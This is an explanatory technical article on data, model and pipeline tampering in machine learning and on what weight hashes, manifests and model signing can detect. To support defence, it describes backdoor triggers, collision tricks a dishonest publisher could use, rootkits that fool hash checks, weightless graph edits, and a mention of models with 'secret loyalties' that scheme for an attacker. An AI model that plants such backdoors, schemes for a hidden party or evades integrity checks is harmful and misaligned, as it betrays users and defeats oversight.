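# Data, model and pipeline tampering in machine learning, and what weight fingerprints can detect

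## How AI systems can be tampered with: data, model and pipeline

Tampering with an AI system means altering it, or something it depends on, without permission. A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers, which gives an intruder more places to interfere than in ordinary software. Data tampering, usually called data poisoning, changes the data a model learns from. Model tampering changes a trained model's weights or layers. Pipeline tampering changes the code, settings or hardware used to train, convert, load or run a model.

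One defence is the weight fingerprint, a short value computed from all the numbers in a trained model. An owner who recorded the value at release can compute it again later, and a different result means the numbers have changed. The comparison covers only those numbers, so its usefulness depends on which part of the system the intruder changed.

Experts disagree about how practical a threat tampering is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody has yet established that tampering is feasible in practice. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say that attacks are already happening, citing text that one person planted in public code repositories. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the safety report lists data poisoning separately from tampering.

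### The path from data to answer

Suppose a company builds a language model that answers questions about cooking. Most models go through much the same stages, and *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, describes each one.

The company first collects text from recipe sites, forum threads and old cookbooks. Anyone who alters that text before or during the copying is tampering with data, and editing a public web page requires no access to the company. Staff and programs then delete duplicates, fill gaps and label the examples. A worker who deliberately mislabels examples is also tampering with data. But the cleaning programs are software, so they belong to the pipeline. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes the danger of a compromised software package silently rewriting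 training data.

Training uses the data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of an input counts towards the output. In a toy model with inputs 4 and 1 and weights 0.5 and 2, the output is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4. Changing the second weight to 3 raises the output to 5 for the same inputs. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in arrays called tensors. The training program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

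A model consists of weights and a computation graph, which is the ordered list of operations (layers) that combine the weights with the input. A model is usually written f_θ, where θ stands for the weights and f for the function that uses them. Model tampering changes θ or the graph that defines f.

At the training stage, the pipeline consists of the training code, the framework that does the arithmetic (commonly PyTorch or JAX), the processors and the settings. Tampering with the settings alone can change the model. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a training mix that draws 80% of its text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who swapped the 80% and 5% shares would get a different model without altering any of the documents.

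Most language models then go through further training. The company fine-tunes the model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and adjusts it again using human raters' scores of its answers. Those scores are also data, so a rater who deliberately rewards wrong answers is tampering with data.

The company saves the result to files, as it did at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. A file in the common safetensors format starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The format doesn't store the computation graph, so the program that loads the file must supply it. Other formats keep the graph with the model. Intel's OpenVINO uses one file for the graph and another for the weights, and an ONNX file can hold both. Altering any of these files in storage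 is the simplest form of model tampering. The coalition observes that different teams tend to handle training, fine-tuning and deployment. The files sit in storage between these stages, where lax permissions could let an insider change the weights unnoticed.

Before release, the company may convert the model so that it runs on cheaper machines. Quantization rounds the weights to low-precision numbers and sometimes also replaces operations in the graph. A popular format for the result is GGUF, a single file that holds the tensors, configuration and tokenizer's vocabulary, as Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers* explains. An intruder who rewrites the conversion program is tampering with the pipeline. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that faulty or malicious quantization code could change the weights or the architecture during conversion.

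The company uploads the weights file to a hub, a website that distributes models, and a user downloads the file. Replacing it on the hub, during the download or on the user's machine is model tampering. On the user's machine, a loader reads the file into memory, a library runs the graph, and a chat template wraps each message in the markers used in the model's training. Changing the loader, library, template or processor is pipeline tampering.

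Finally, a malicious question from a user, or an instruction hidden in a document that the model reads while answering, can make an unaltered system misbehave. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It doesn't change the training data, the model or the pipeline, so it isn't one of the three kinds of tampering.

### Where the boundaries fall

The level of tampering depends on what the intruder altered, even if the damage appears elsewhere. Poisoning recipes in the training data changes the model's weights, but it is data tampering because the intruder altered the recipes. A doctored converter also changes the weights, but it is pipeline tampering because the intruder altered the converter. An attacker who trains a poisoned copy of the model separately and swaps it for the real one has tampered with the model, because they replaced the victim's weights without altering the victim's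 training data.

Chat templates are the hardest case to classify. A template is a small script that prepares the model's input, so it belongs to the pipeline and not to the trained network. But GGUF files store the template in their metadata, according to NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, so it is in the same file as the weights. A fingerprint of the entire file would cover the template, but a fingerprint of the weights alone would not.

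A weight fingerprint also misses changes to the computation graph, which is part of the model. *ShadowLogic* (2025), a paper on backdoors in the graph, recommends hashing or signing the full graph definition along with the weights. If the files contain no graph and a library builds it at loading time, an intruder's edit to the library counts as pipeline tampering, even though the resulting model has the wrong layers.

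An attack can tamper with both the model and the pipeline. *HAMLOCK* (2025), for example, combines a very small change to the weights with a change to the hardware.

### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose the cooking model answers every question properly until somebody mentions a copper teapot, and then recommends pancakes whatever the question. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase "copper teapot" is its trigger.

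For image classifiers, the trigger is often a small patch. *HAMLOCK* gives the standard formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where x is the original image and δ is the pattern, for instance a small red square. The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, so the new image x′ differs from x only inside the patch. A backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on ordinary test images because none of them carries the patch, so high test accuracy is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

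An attacker can introduce a backdoor through the data, the model or the pipeline. They can plant training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted answer, or edit the weights directly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) adds control of the source code as a route, particularly when a developer outsources training. Calling a change a backdoor describes its effect but doesn't identify where it was made.

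### Integrity, secrecy and ordinary change

Information security aims for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means secrecy, and availability means that a system works when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity for AI as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour.

Confidentiality and integrity can fail separately. A thief who copies a company's weights has breached confidentiality, but the originals are unchanged and their fingerprint still matches. A model that anyone may download has no secret weights to steal, but an intruder can still replace the file on the hub. However, RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in a guide to attacks, groups stealing a model with altering or replacing one.

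Tampering also differs from ordinary updating, although the weights alone may not show the difference. Developers routinely fine-tune models, quantize them and release new versions. Each of these changes the weights, so operators would soon ignore a check that raised an alarm at every change. Developers also train adapters, small add-on networks that customise a model without changing its original weights. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, treats a fine-tuned model as a new item with two recorded ingredients, the base model and the extra dataset. In *Building Trust in AI*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller point out from their work at Intel Labs that organisations often need to replace one component without rebuilding everything else.

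Tampering differs from legitimate changes to a model in that it is done without permission. *TamperNN* (2019), an early paper on detecting altered neural networks, defines an attack as any action on the weights by someone other than the model's creator or operator. This definition works well for outsiders but poorly for insiders, because an engineer at the company may be allowed to open the weights file but not to put a backdoor in it. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about senior leaders, who can often override security controls. Their phrase "secret or unauthorized" covers a change that a chief executive orders and hides. Permission is better defined by whether a change went through an approved process than by who made it.

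### Other ways of dividing the field

The division into data, model and pipeline is close to one that three Microsoft researchers, Stokes, England and Kane, published in 2021 in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They distinguished data poisoning, software poisoning and model poisoning, the last of which covers changes to a model's "parameters or structure". They also proposed a system called VAMP, which hashes and signs the datasets, software and models in a machine-learning project. VAMP also protects the data on which people test or use the finished model. Data tampering in the narrower sense excludes changes to that data, because the model does not learn from it.

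C2PA takes its three categories from the VAMP paper, so their agreement is not independent support for the scheme. The VAMP paper defines software poisoning by the software that trains a model, and C2PA extends it to include the software that runs one. C2PA also lists separately "trojan" attacks that hide a payload in unimportant layers or add fake layers, on the ground that they barely affect accuracy. These attacks are model tampering because they alter layers. Pipeline tampering is broader than software poisoning under either definition, because it also covers hardware and settings.

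Banerjee and Aarne (IAPS) classify tampering by the attacker's goal. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a consistent political bias, through backdoors, to "secret loyalties", in which a model would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable of this but expect future ones to be.

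Among the ways to tamper with a model, they rank poisoned training data first and direct changes to weights well below it, because they consider direct changes easy to spot. This is true of crude edits, since weights set to zero stand out and random noise makes the loss jump. The small, targeted change in *HAMLOCK* is meant to leave ordinary accuracy alone, so watching for a jump in the loss does not help detect it. They take the replacement of a whole model seriously and recommend checksums of the weights to guard against it. They call bugs planted in training infrastructure quite plausible but leave them out of scope. Much of the pipeline therefore gets little attention, even though their definition of integrity includes it.

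Other sources use these terms differently. The network company Cisco (2025) classes poisoned training data as "model manipulation and tampering", and OWASP, a software-security foundation, makes it one branch of "broad model poisoning". The Coalition for Secure AI uses four categories instead of three: data, model, application and infrastructure. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) treats the template layer as a separate target from training data and weights. None of these schemes is wrong, but a category that combines poisoned data with edited weights is poorly suited to judging fingerprints, because the two present an investigator with very different situations.

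### What happens to the final weights

If someone edits a saved model, its owner may have a fingerprint from before the edit, but a model trained on poisoned data never had an untampered version. The developer cannot easily create one for comparison by retraining on clean data, because machine learning training is hard to repeat exactly, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note. In the table, "an honest process" means the same process without the intruder's change.

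| Level | What the intruder alters | Who could do it | Do the final weights differ from those of an honest process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web pages, training records, labels, raters' scores | Anyone who can edit a site that developers copy; labellers and raters; staff with access to private datasets | Yes, if the altered examples get past filtering and into training |
| Model | Saved weights, adapters, the computation graph | Anyone who can write to the storage, the hub account or the server; anyone who can intercept a download | Yes if the intruder changes the weights; no if only the graph changes |
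| Pipeline | Training code and settings, converters, chat templates, loaders, libraries, hardware | Software maintainers, cloud and operations staff, outside training firms, hardware suppliers | Usually yes if the change acts during training or conversion; no if it acts only while the model loads or runs |

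## What a cryptographic hash of the weights proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for checking files, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. SHA-256 starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in the file one 512-bit block at a time. The value after the last block is the digest. SHA-256 uses no secret and no randomness, so the same file gives the same digest on every machine.

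Matching digests are strong evidence that two files are identical, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. They are not mathematical proof. A 10-gigabyte model has 80 billion bits, so there are 2^80,000,000,000 possible files of that size but only 2^256 possible digests, and many different files must share a digest.

### Two attackers, two kinds of resistance

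Write H(x) for the digest of a file x. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page, defines the properties that a good hash function should have, and two of them matter for tampering. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a file x, it is infeasible to find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x). Collision resistance means that it is infeasible to find any two different files with the same digest. (A further property, preimage resistance, stops people from working back from a digest to a file that produces it. It matters less here, because an intruder usually has the file already.)

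The definitions differ in who chooses x. Suppose the cooking company from the previous section publishes an honest model and records its digest. An outsider breaks into the company's hub account and wants to swap in a model with the copper-teapot backdoor. The honest file already exists and the outsider can't alter its digest, so they need a second preimage.

A dishonest publisher has more freedom because they choose both files. They can prepare a clean model and a backdoored one, then make small, harmless changes to each until some clean version and some backdoored version share a digest. An auditor tests the clean version and vouches for its digest, but users receive the backdoored version, and their check succeeds. Only collision resistance prevents this. The last bits of millions of weights can change without any visible effect, so a weight file offers far more variants than the search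 needs. An employee who can insert chosen bytes into an honest model before the company records its digest has some of the same freedom.

*Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) measures each property by the work needed to break it, so a strength of N bits means about 2^N operations. NIST (2022) has withdrawn that guide, but NIST's current page gives the same strengths for SHA-256.

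If somebody damages a file by accident, or swaps it without trying to match the digest, the chance that the digest still matches is about 2^-256, or one in 10^77. This assumes that the digests of different files are as unrelated as random numbers, as they should be with a good hash function. An outsider who tries one altered file after another would need about 2^256 attempts if the original file is short. Long files are slightly weaker because hashing them produces many intermediate values, and an attacker gains by matching any one of them. NIST puts the second-preimage strength of SHA-256 at 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A 10-gigabyte model has about 156 million blocks, so L is about 27 and the strength is about 229 bits. For the longest file that SHA-256 accepts, Dang gives 201 bits.

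Collisions take much less computation to find. If the dishonest publisher makes 2^128 clean versions and 2^128 backdoored ones, they can form 2^256 pairs. Each pair has a 2^-256 chance of matching, so they can expect about one match. The strength of SHA-256 against collisions is therefore 128 bits, half the length of the digest. Finding a collision is still infeasible, because 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, and a cluster computing a billion billion digests every second would need about 11 trillion years to compute that many.

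No one has proved that SHA-256 has these strengths. Confidence in it comes from years of failed attempts to break it, and the published collision attacks work only on cut-down versions. An ordinary computer can find a collision for the older MD5 function in seconds, and NIST disallowed SHA-1, another older function, for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, built a backdoor by repeatedly altering the weights of a face-recognition network and keeping the versions that worked best. They suggested that an attacker could also require the altered file to keep the original's MD5 or SHA-1 digest. Because the original file already exists in their scenario, the attacker would need a second preimage, and the practical attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 produce only collisions. These weaknesses would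 mainly help a dishonest publisher, who can create both colliding files before releasing one.

People who compare digests by eye often check only the first few characters, which loses most of the protection. Dang notes that cutting a digest to 96 bits reduces its collision strength to 48 bits. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits. An outsider would need about four billion attempts to match them, and a publisher who controlled both files would need about 65,000 versions of each. An ordinary computer can do either, because an attacker who varies only the end of the file doesn't have to rehash the rest.

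### One changed bit

A tiny example network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes 0.5a + 2b and the second computes a − b. An operation called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the first unit, plus three times the second, plus a constant (a bias) of 1. For inputs 4 and 1, the hidden units give 4 and 3, and the output is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14.

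The model has seven weights in three tensors. In the float32 format each number takes 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. In hexadecimal, the model is these 28 bytes:

```
hidden.weight   3F000000  40000000  3F800000  BF800000    (0.5, 2, 1, -1)
output.weight   3F800000  40400000                        (1, 3)
output.bias     3F800000                                  (1)
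```

Suppose an intruder flips the lowest bit of the first weight. The stored value changes from 3F000000 to 3F000001, which raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2^-24, or about 0.50000006. With inputs 4 and 1, the first hidden unit should now give about 4.00000024. But float32 has no number between 4 and about 4.00000048, so the result rounds to 4, the output is still exactly 14, and a test on this input would not reveal the change.

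SHA-256 mixes its input bits so thoroughly that any change to the weights, however small, flips on average half of the digest's 256 bits. Nobody can therefore tell from two different digests whether an intruder flipped one bit or replaced the whole model.

Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, from a security blog, applied the same check to a small image classifier that recognises huskies. The author changed one number, the bias of the last layer, from about −0.04 to 100, and the model gave a picture that wasn't a husky a score of 86%. To guard against such edits, the author recorded the SHA-256 digest of the original model file:

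```
681226449b772fa06ec87c44b9dae724c69530d5d46d5449ff298849e5808b86
```

The program that serves the model recomputes the model file's digest and stops if it differs from the original. The file contains the architecture as well as the weights, so the check covers both.

### Finding which layer changed

A single digest gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole file. To find out where a change is, the owner can hash each tensor separately and keep the results in a manifest:

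1. Sort the tensors by name.
2. Write out each tensor's numbers as bytes, always in the same order.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of those bytes.
4. Record a row with the tensor's name, shape, number type, length in bytes and digest.
5. Join the rows, with the number of rows at the start and each field's length in front of it, and hash the result.

The last step produces a 32-byte top digest of the entire manifest. The owner has to protect only this digest. The owner can store the manifest anywhere, because anyone can hash it again and compare the result with the top digest before relying on the manifest.

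To check a model, the user builds a new manifest from the file and compares it with the reference, row by row. A tensor has been removed if its name appears only in the reference, and added if its name appears only in the new manifest. If the name appears in both but the rows differ, the tensor has changed. In the comparison below, an intruder has flipped the bit in the tiny network, deleted its bias and added a tensor. Each letter stands for a 64-character digest.

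| Tensor | Shape | Number type | Bytes | Reference digest | New digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden.weight | 2 × 2 | float32 | 16 | A | D | Altered |
| output.weight | 1 × 2 | float32 | 8 | B | B | Unchanged |
| output.bias | 1 | float32 | 4 | C | none | Removed |
| extra.weight | 1 × 1 | float32 | 4 | none | E | Added |

Most layers store their weights in one or two tensors, so a tensor's name usually identifies its layer too. If an intruder only renames a tensor, its row disappears and a row with the same digest appears under the new name, so the owner can detect the renaming. The digests don't show how large a change is, so the owner needs the original weights to measure it.

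Cryptographers often arrange digests in a Merkle tree instead of a flat list. The method works on tensors or on equal pieces of a file, and developers can apply it to training data as well:

1. Hash each piece, with a marker byte 0 in front. These digests are the leaves of the tree.
2. Take the leaves in neighbouring pairs and hash each pair together, with a marker byte 1 in front. If one is left over, carry it up unchanged.
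3. Repeat the second step on the new row of digests until only one remains. This is the root, and it does the job of the top digest.

The marker bytes distinguish leaves from inner digests. Without them, an attacker could present two concatenated digests as a piece of the model.

The tree lets a user check one piece without the full list of digests. A 10-gigabyte file cut into one-megabyte pieces has 10,000 leaves and 14 levels above them. To check one piece, the user hashes it, combines the result with at most 14 neighbouring digests on the way up, and compares the outcome with the root. Those 14 digests take 448 bytes, while the full list takes 320,000. To find a single altered piece, the owner starts at the root, compares the two digests below it with those of the reference tree, and follows the one that differs. Repeating this at each level leads to the altered piece after 14 steps.

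Hash trees handle added layers less well than flat manifests do. Inserting a tensor in the middle of the list shifts every later one, so the pairs change and much of the tree no longer matches, even though the intruder touched only one layer. A flat manifest avoids this because the user matches rows by name. It is also small, with 32,000 bytes of digests for a model with 1,000 tensors. For most models, the flat manifest is the better way to identify a changed layer. The tree is more useful for very large tensors, or when a user downloads a model in pieces and wants to check each as it arrives.

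### Gaps that a stronger hash cannot close

Some schemes fail although nobody has broken the hash function. Suppose that a program joins the raw bytes of all tensors and hashes the result. One model has the tensors [1, 2] and [3], and another has [1] and [2, 3]. Both give the program the same twelve bytes:

```
3F800000  40000000  40400000
```

The digests match because the program discards the boundaries between tensors before hashing, which makes the inputs identical. A longer digest wouldn't restore those boundaries. The program also leaves out each tensor's shape, and a 2 × 3 table and a 3 × 2 table can contain the same six numbers in the same order. It leaves out the number type too, although the bytes 3F800000 represent 1 in float32 and 1,065,353,216 as an integer. An intruder who changed only a tensor's recorded shape or type could therefore change what the model computes without changing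 the digest.

The manifest avoids this by recording the name, shape, type and length of every tensor. The length in front of each field prevents the same problem in the list itself by showing where the field ends. NIST has also standardised TupleHash, a function that hashes a sequence of separate items without losing the boundaries between them. A digest of a complete safetensors file avoids the problem too, because the file includes a header with the names and shapes.

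Layers without weights are a more serious gap. ReLU, for example, has no numbers of its own, so it has no tensor and no row in the manifest. When the tiny network receives the inputs 1 and 4, its hidden units compute 8.5 and −3, ReLU turns the −3 into zero, and the output is 8.5 + 0 + 1 = 9.5. If an intruder deletes ReLU from the computation graph, the output becomes 8.5 − 9 + 1 = 0.5, but all seven weights and every digest of them stay the same. An intruder can also add operations that have no weights, and researchers have tested backdoors of this sort.

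The owner therefore has to hash the graph too. One way is to list each operation's type, settings, input sources and output destinations, and add the digest of that list to the manifest as another row. If the model file contains no graph and a library builds it at loading time, the owner has to record the configuration file and the exact version of the library code instead. The tokenizer and the chat template can also have rows. Each added row extends what the top digest covers, but also adds something that can change for reasons other than tampering.

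### Mismatches without tampering

A digest depends on bytes, and the same model can be stored as many different byte strings. The number 0.5 is 3F000000 in float32, 3800 in float16 and 3F00 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. Converting a model from one format to another changes the digest of every tensor, even where the numbers stay the same. Often the numbers change too. For example, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.09998 in float16. To check a converted model, a user can convert a trusted original with the same program and settings and compare the two results. This works only if the program always produces identical output, and it can't reveal a fault in the program.

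Developers often split large models into several files. If a hub splits a model into four files where the developer used two, the file digests no longer match, but the digest of each tensor still does, so a per-tensor manifest remains valid. It also remains valid if someone adds a comment to a file's header or changes the order of the tensors on disk.

A network also stops matching its manifest if its hidden units are reordered. In the tiny network, the two hidden units can swap places if their output weights swap too. The first tensor then contains 1, −1, 0.5, 2 and the second contains 3, 1. Both digests change, but the output for inputs 4 and 1 is still 3 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 14. The output for every other input also stays the same, apart from rounding differences in the last digits in larger networks. A layer with n hidden units has n! such orderings, which is more than three million for ten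 units.

Authorised fine-tuning changes the model, usually including most of its tensors, so the developer has to record a new reference for each release. Comparing the new weights with the old manifest is still useful when the developer meant to train only some layers, because a changed digest in any other layer needs an explanation. If the developer trains an adapter instead, every tensor of the base model should still match.

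Watermarks, hidden marks that developers put into a model to identify its owner, also alter the weights. In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020) objected that ordinary watermarks change a model permanently, and designed one that its owner can remove completely. Their method takes two digits from each of a set of less important weights to form a list of whole numbers. Suppose that 20 is the most common number and 23 never occurs. The method raises every 22 to 23 and every 21 to 22, which frees 21. Each 20 can then carry one bit of the message by staying at 20 for a 0 or becoming 21 for a 1. Reversing the steps recovers the message and the original weights.

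In tests by Guan and colleagues, embedding the watermark changed the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The watermarked model won't match a digest of the original, but it will once the owner extracts the watermark. The embedded message can also serve as an integrity check, since an altered model no longer agrees with it. This check depends on a secret, because an intruder who could write a valid message could alter the model and then add a fresh watermark. Guan and colleagues encrypt the message before embedding it.

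Some networks are run with random noise added to their weights, or with parts switched off at random, to show how uncertain an answer is. Dumford and Scheirer point out that if this alters the stored file, the digests will never match. Making the random changes only in memory avoids the problem.

A similarity hash, which changes little when the model changes little, would tolerate some of these differences. It would also tolerate a small malicious edit, and the intruder chooses the size of the edit. For a strict check, it is better to keep the exact digest and record a new reference after every approved change.

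### What a match leaves open

When a model's digest equals the reference, the user can conclude that its bytes are the same as when somebody recorded the reference, but not that the model was safe at that time. Suppose someone planted the copper-teapot examples in the cooking company's training data, and the company recorded its first digest after training. The reference digest then comes from a backdoored model, so every faithful copy will match it and carry the backdoor. The same is true if the intruder altered the training code, or a converter that ran before the company took the digest.

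Recording digests earlier and more often helps somewhat. A company can hash the model at each handover, such as when training ends and again when fine-tuning starts. If the two digests differ, somebody changed the file in storage. But training, fine-tuning and conversion are supposed to change the weights, and a digest can't distinguish the intended changes from an intruder's.

A match also shows only that the file was unchanged at the moment of the check. Dumford and Scheirer recommend hashing the model file periodically, but a nightly check would miss an intruder who swapped the file for an hour and then restored the original. Checking the file each time the program loads it removes most of that risk, provided the program hashes the same bytes it then uses.

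An intruder may also replace the model with an older release that has a known flaw. That file is genuine and its hash matches the reference hash for that release, so the user has to know which version to expect.

### Keeping the reference out of reach

The comparison depends on the reference digest. Hubs and websites often display a digest beside the file, which helps detect damaged downloads. But an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the digest as well, so that the two still match. Embrace The Red kept the digest apart from the model, in a metadata file or the program's source code, so that an intruder would have to alter both the model and the digest. This adds little protection if one password, such as an administrator's, gives write access to both places.

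The hashing program needs protection too. An intruder with full control of a machine can install a rootkit, software that changes what other programs see. Dumford and Scheirer explain how a rootkit can keep a copy of the original model and supply it to the hashing program while the rest of the machine runs the backdoored one. The digest then matches the reference because the program has hashed the original file. It is safer to move the storage device or a copy of the file to a separate machine that the intruder doesn't control and compute the digest there.

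Users who download a model from a stranger have no earlier digest to compare it with, so the developer can sign the manifest with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, wherever the manifest is stored. Instead of protecting a digest for every release, the developer has to protect one private key and make sure that users have the right public key. An intruder who steals the private key, or persuades users to accept a false public key, can sign a manifest for a tampered model, and it will pass the check.

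Forging signatures without the private key may also have become easier. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies confirmed on 5 December 2026 that tests of unreleased AI models had uncovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected algorithms, and the government sees no immediate and widespread threat. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, interprets the official warning and concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Two common signature systems, ECDSA P-256 and Ed25519, use such curves. Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027 (The Hacker News, 2026), although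 Google did not mention the discoveries.

If Valsorda is right, someone who knows the method could sign a false manifest in a developer's name. The tampered model would match that manifest even if SHA-256 had no flaw. A user who had kept the true digest offline would still notice the difference. Developers who rely on signatures can re-sign their manifests with ML-DSA, one of the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards but also calls on cryptographers to urgently re-examine their projections, because AI is making analysis tools more capable. None of these announcements identifies a weakness in a hash function.

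## Signing systems built and measured

A signed manifest protects users even if an intruder replaces both a model and the digest beside it, because the intruder can't sign a new manifest without the cooking company's private key. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, uses identity certificates to help users know which public key belongs to the company, and a public log to help the company find out if somebody else signs in its name.

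### Certificates and public logs

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A certificate authority issues it, and users who trust the authority don't have to collect every developer's key themselves. Ordinary certificates last for months or years, and the developer has to guard the matching private key throughout. Google, which helped to build the model-signing tools described below, thinks the average developer doesn't want that job. With Sigstore, nobody has to keep a long-lived key:

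1. The developer, or the program that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub and receives a token that confirms the identity.
2. The signing program makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the model's manifest and enters the signature and the certificate in a public log.
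5. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the developer publishes this proof with the model.

Users then check for an identity, such as the cooking company's release account, and don't need to know the key. The log entry has a timestamp, so users can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the developer signed.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change old ones undetected. It is a hash tree like those described in the previous section, with one leaf for each signing event. If the operator altered an old entry, the tree would no longer match the roots that outsiders had saved.

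An insider who can log in to a company's release account, or a thief who steals the login, can still sign a bad model with Sigstore, but can't do so secretly because the signature appears in the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log helps the company only if somebody watches it for the company's name. Similarly, if a publisher gives auditors one model and a particular customer another, both signatures are in the log, but someone has to notice that there are two.

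### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies these ideas to models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS treats a model as a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through the procedure:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, with SHA-256 or a similar function.
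2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest, using Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or a bare private key.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key into one small file. If the developer used Sigstore, this file also contains the proof from the log.
5. The developer stores this detached signature beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
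6. The user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the identity the user named. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

In the last step, the user has to name the expected identity, because a program that accepted any valid signature would also accept one an intruder made with their own account.

Red Hat's engineers used the procedure to sign and verify a two-billion-parameter model from IBM, then deleted its configuration file and verified it again. The second check failed although the weights had not changed. OMS therefore covers more than a weight fingerprint does, including any chat template in the folder. It doesn't cover the library that loads the model, which is outside the folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out that its attack on templates still works if publishers sign only the weights. Signing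 and checking the whole bundle stops that attack, but few publishers on open hubs do it.

One signature over the whole manifest also prevents someone from combining the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another. Separate signatures on each file would allow that, since each signature would still be valid. But OMS records digests of files, not tensors, so the manifest stops matching if someone splits the same weights differently across files.

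### Who signs and who checks

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues released the first stable version of Model Signing on 4 April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). They recommended checking the signature when a developer uploads a model to a hub, when someone chooses it for an application and when someone builds another model from it. The format became a published specification on 25 June so that other companies could write compatible software (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

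Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge, and users can verify them with the open-source tool. However, under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the model, the signature and the public certificate from the same service. Anyone who downloads a new certificate with every model must trust that service, so keeping an earlier copy is safer. NVIDIA's own software for running models checks ordinary checksums automatically, but the company's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task for the user. Google was testing OMS on its Kaggle hub in July 2025, according to Pearcy's *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (2025).

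Signature checking has lagged behind signing. KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines, usually downloads the model each time a server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposed that KServe verify OMS signatures during the download, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026. A separate add-on can check models already on disk if operators install it and point it at them.

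The proposal deals with two attacks that don't require forging a signature. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so Kliukovkin wants the server to refuse to start if the signature is missing or wrong. The attacker can also substitute an older model that the same developer signed, so the server has to check the model's name and version too. The server checks only at startup, so it would miss later changes to the files on disk or the weights in memory.

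### How long hashing takes

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured a tool that checks a model's SHA-256 digest before loading it. A file of 1 GiB took 3.334 seconds, or about 307 MiB per second. A language model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB, which is about 133,500 MiB. At Dhekne's speed, hashing it would take

133,500 ÷ 307 ≈ 435 seconds,

or a little over seven minutes. A company that starts new servers whenever demand rises would not want to add seven minutes to each start.

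It may not have to, because hashing can happen during the download. Kliukovkin timed both approaches with a 140 GB test file:

| Method | Time for 140 GB | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 2,220 seconds | none |
| Hash each part as it arrives | 2,220 seconds | less than 0.1% |
| Download first, then hash | 3,407 seconds | 53% |

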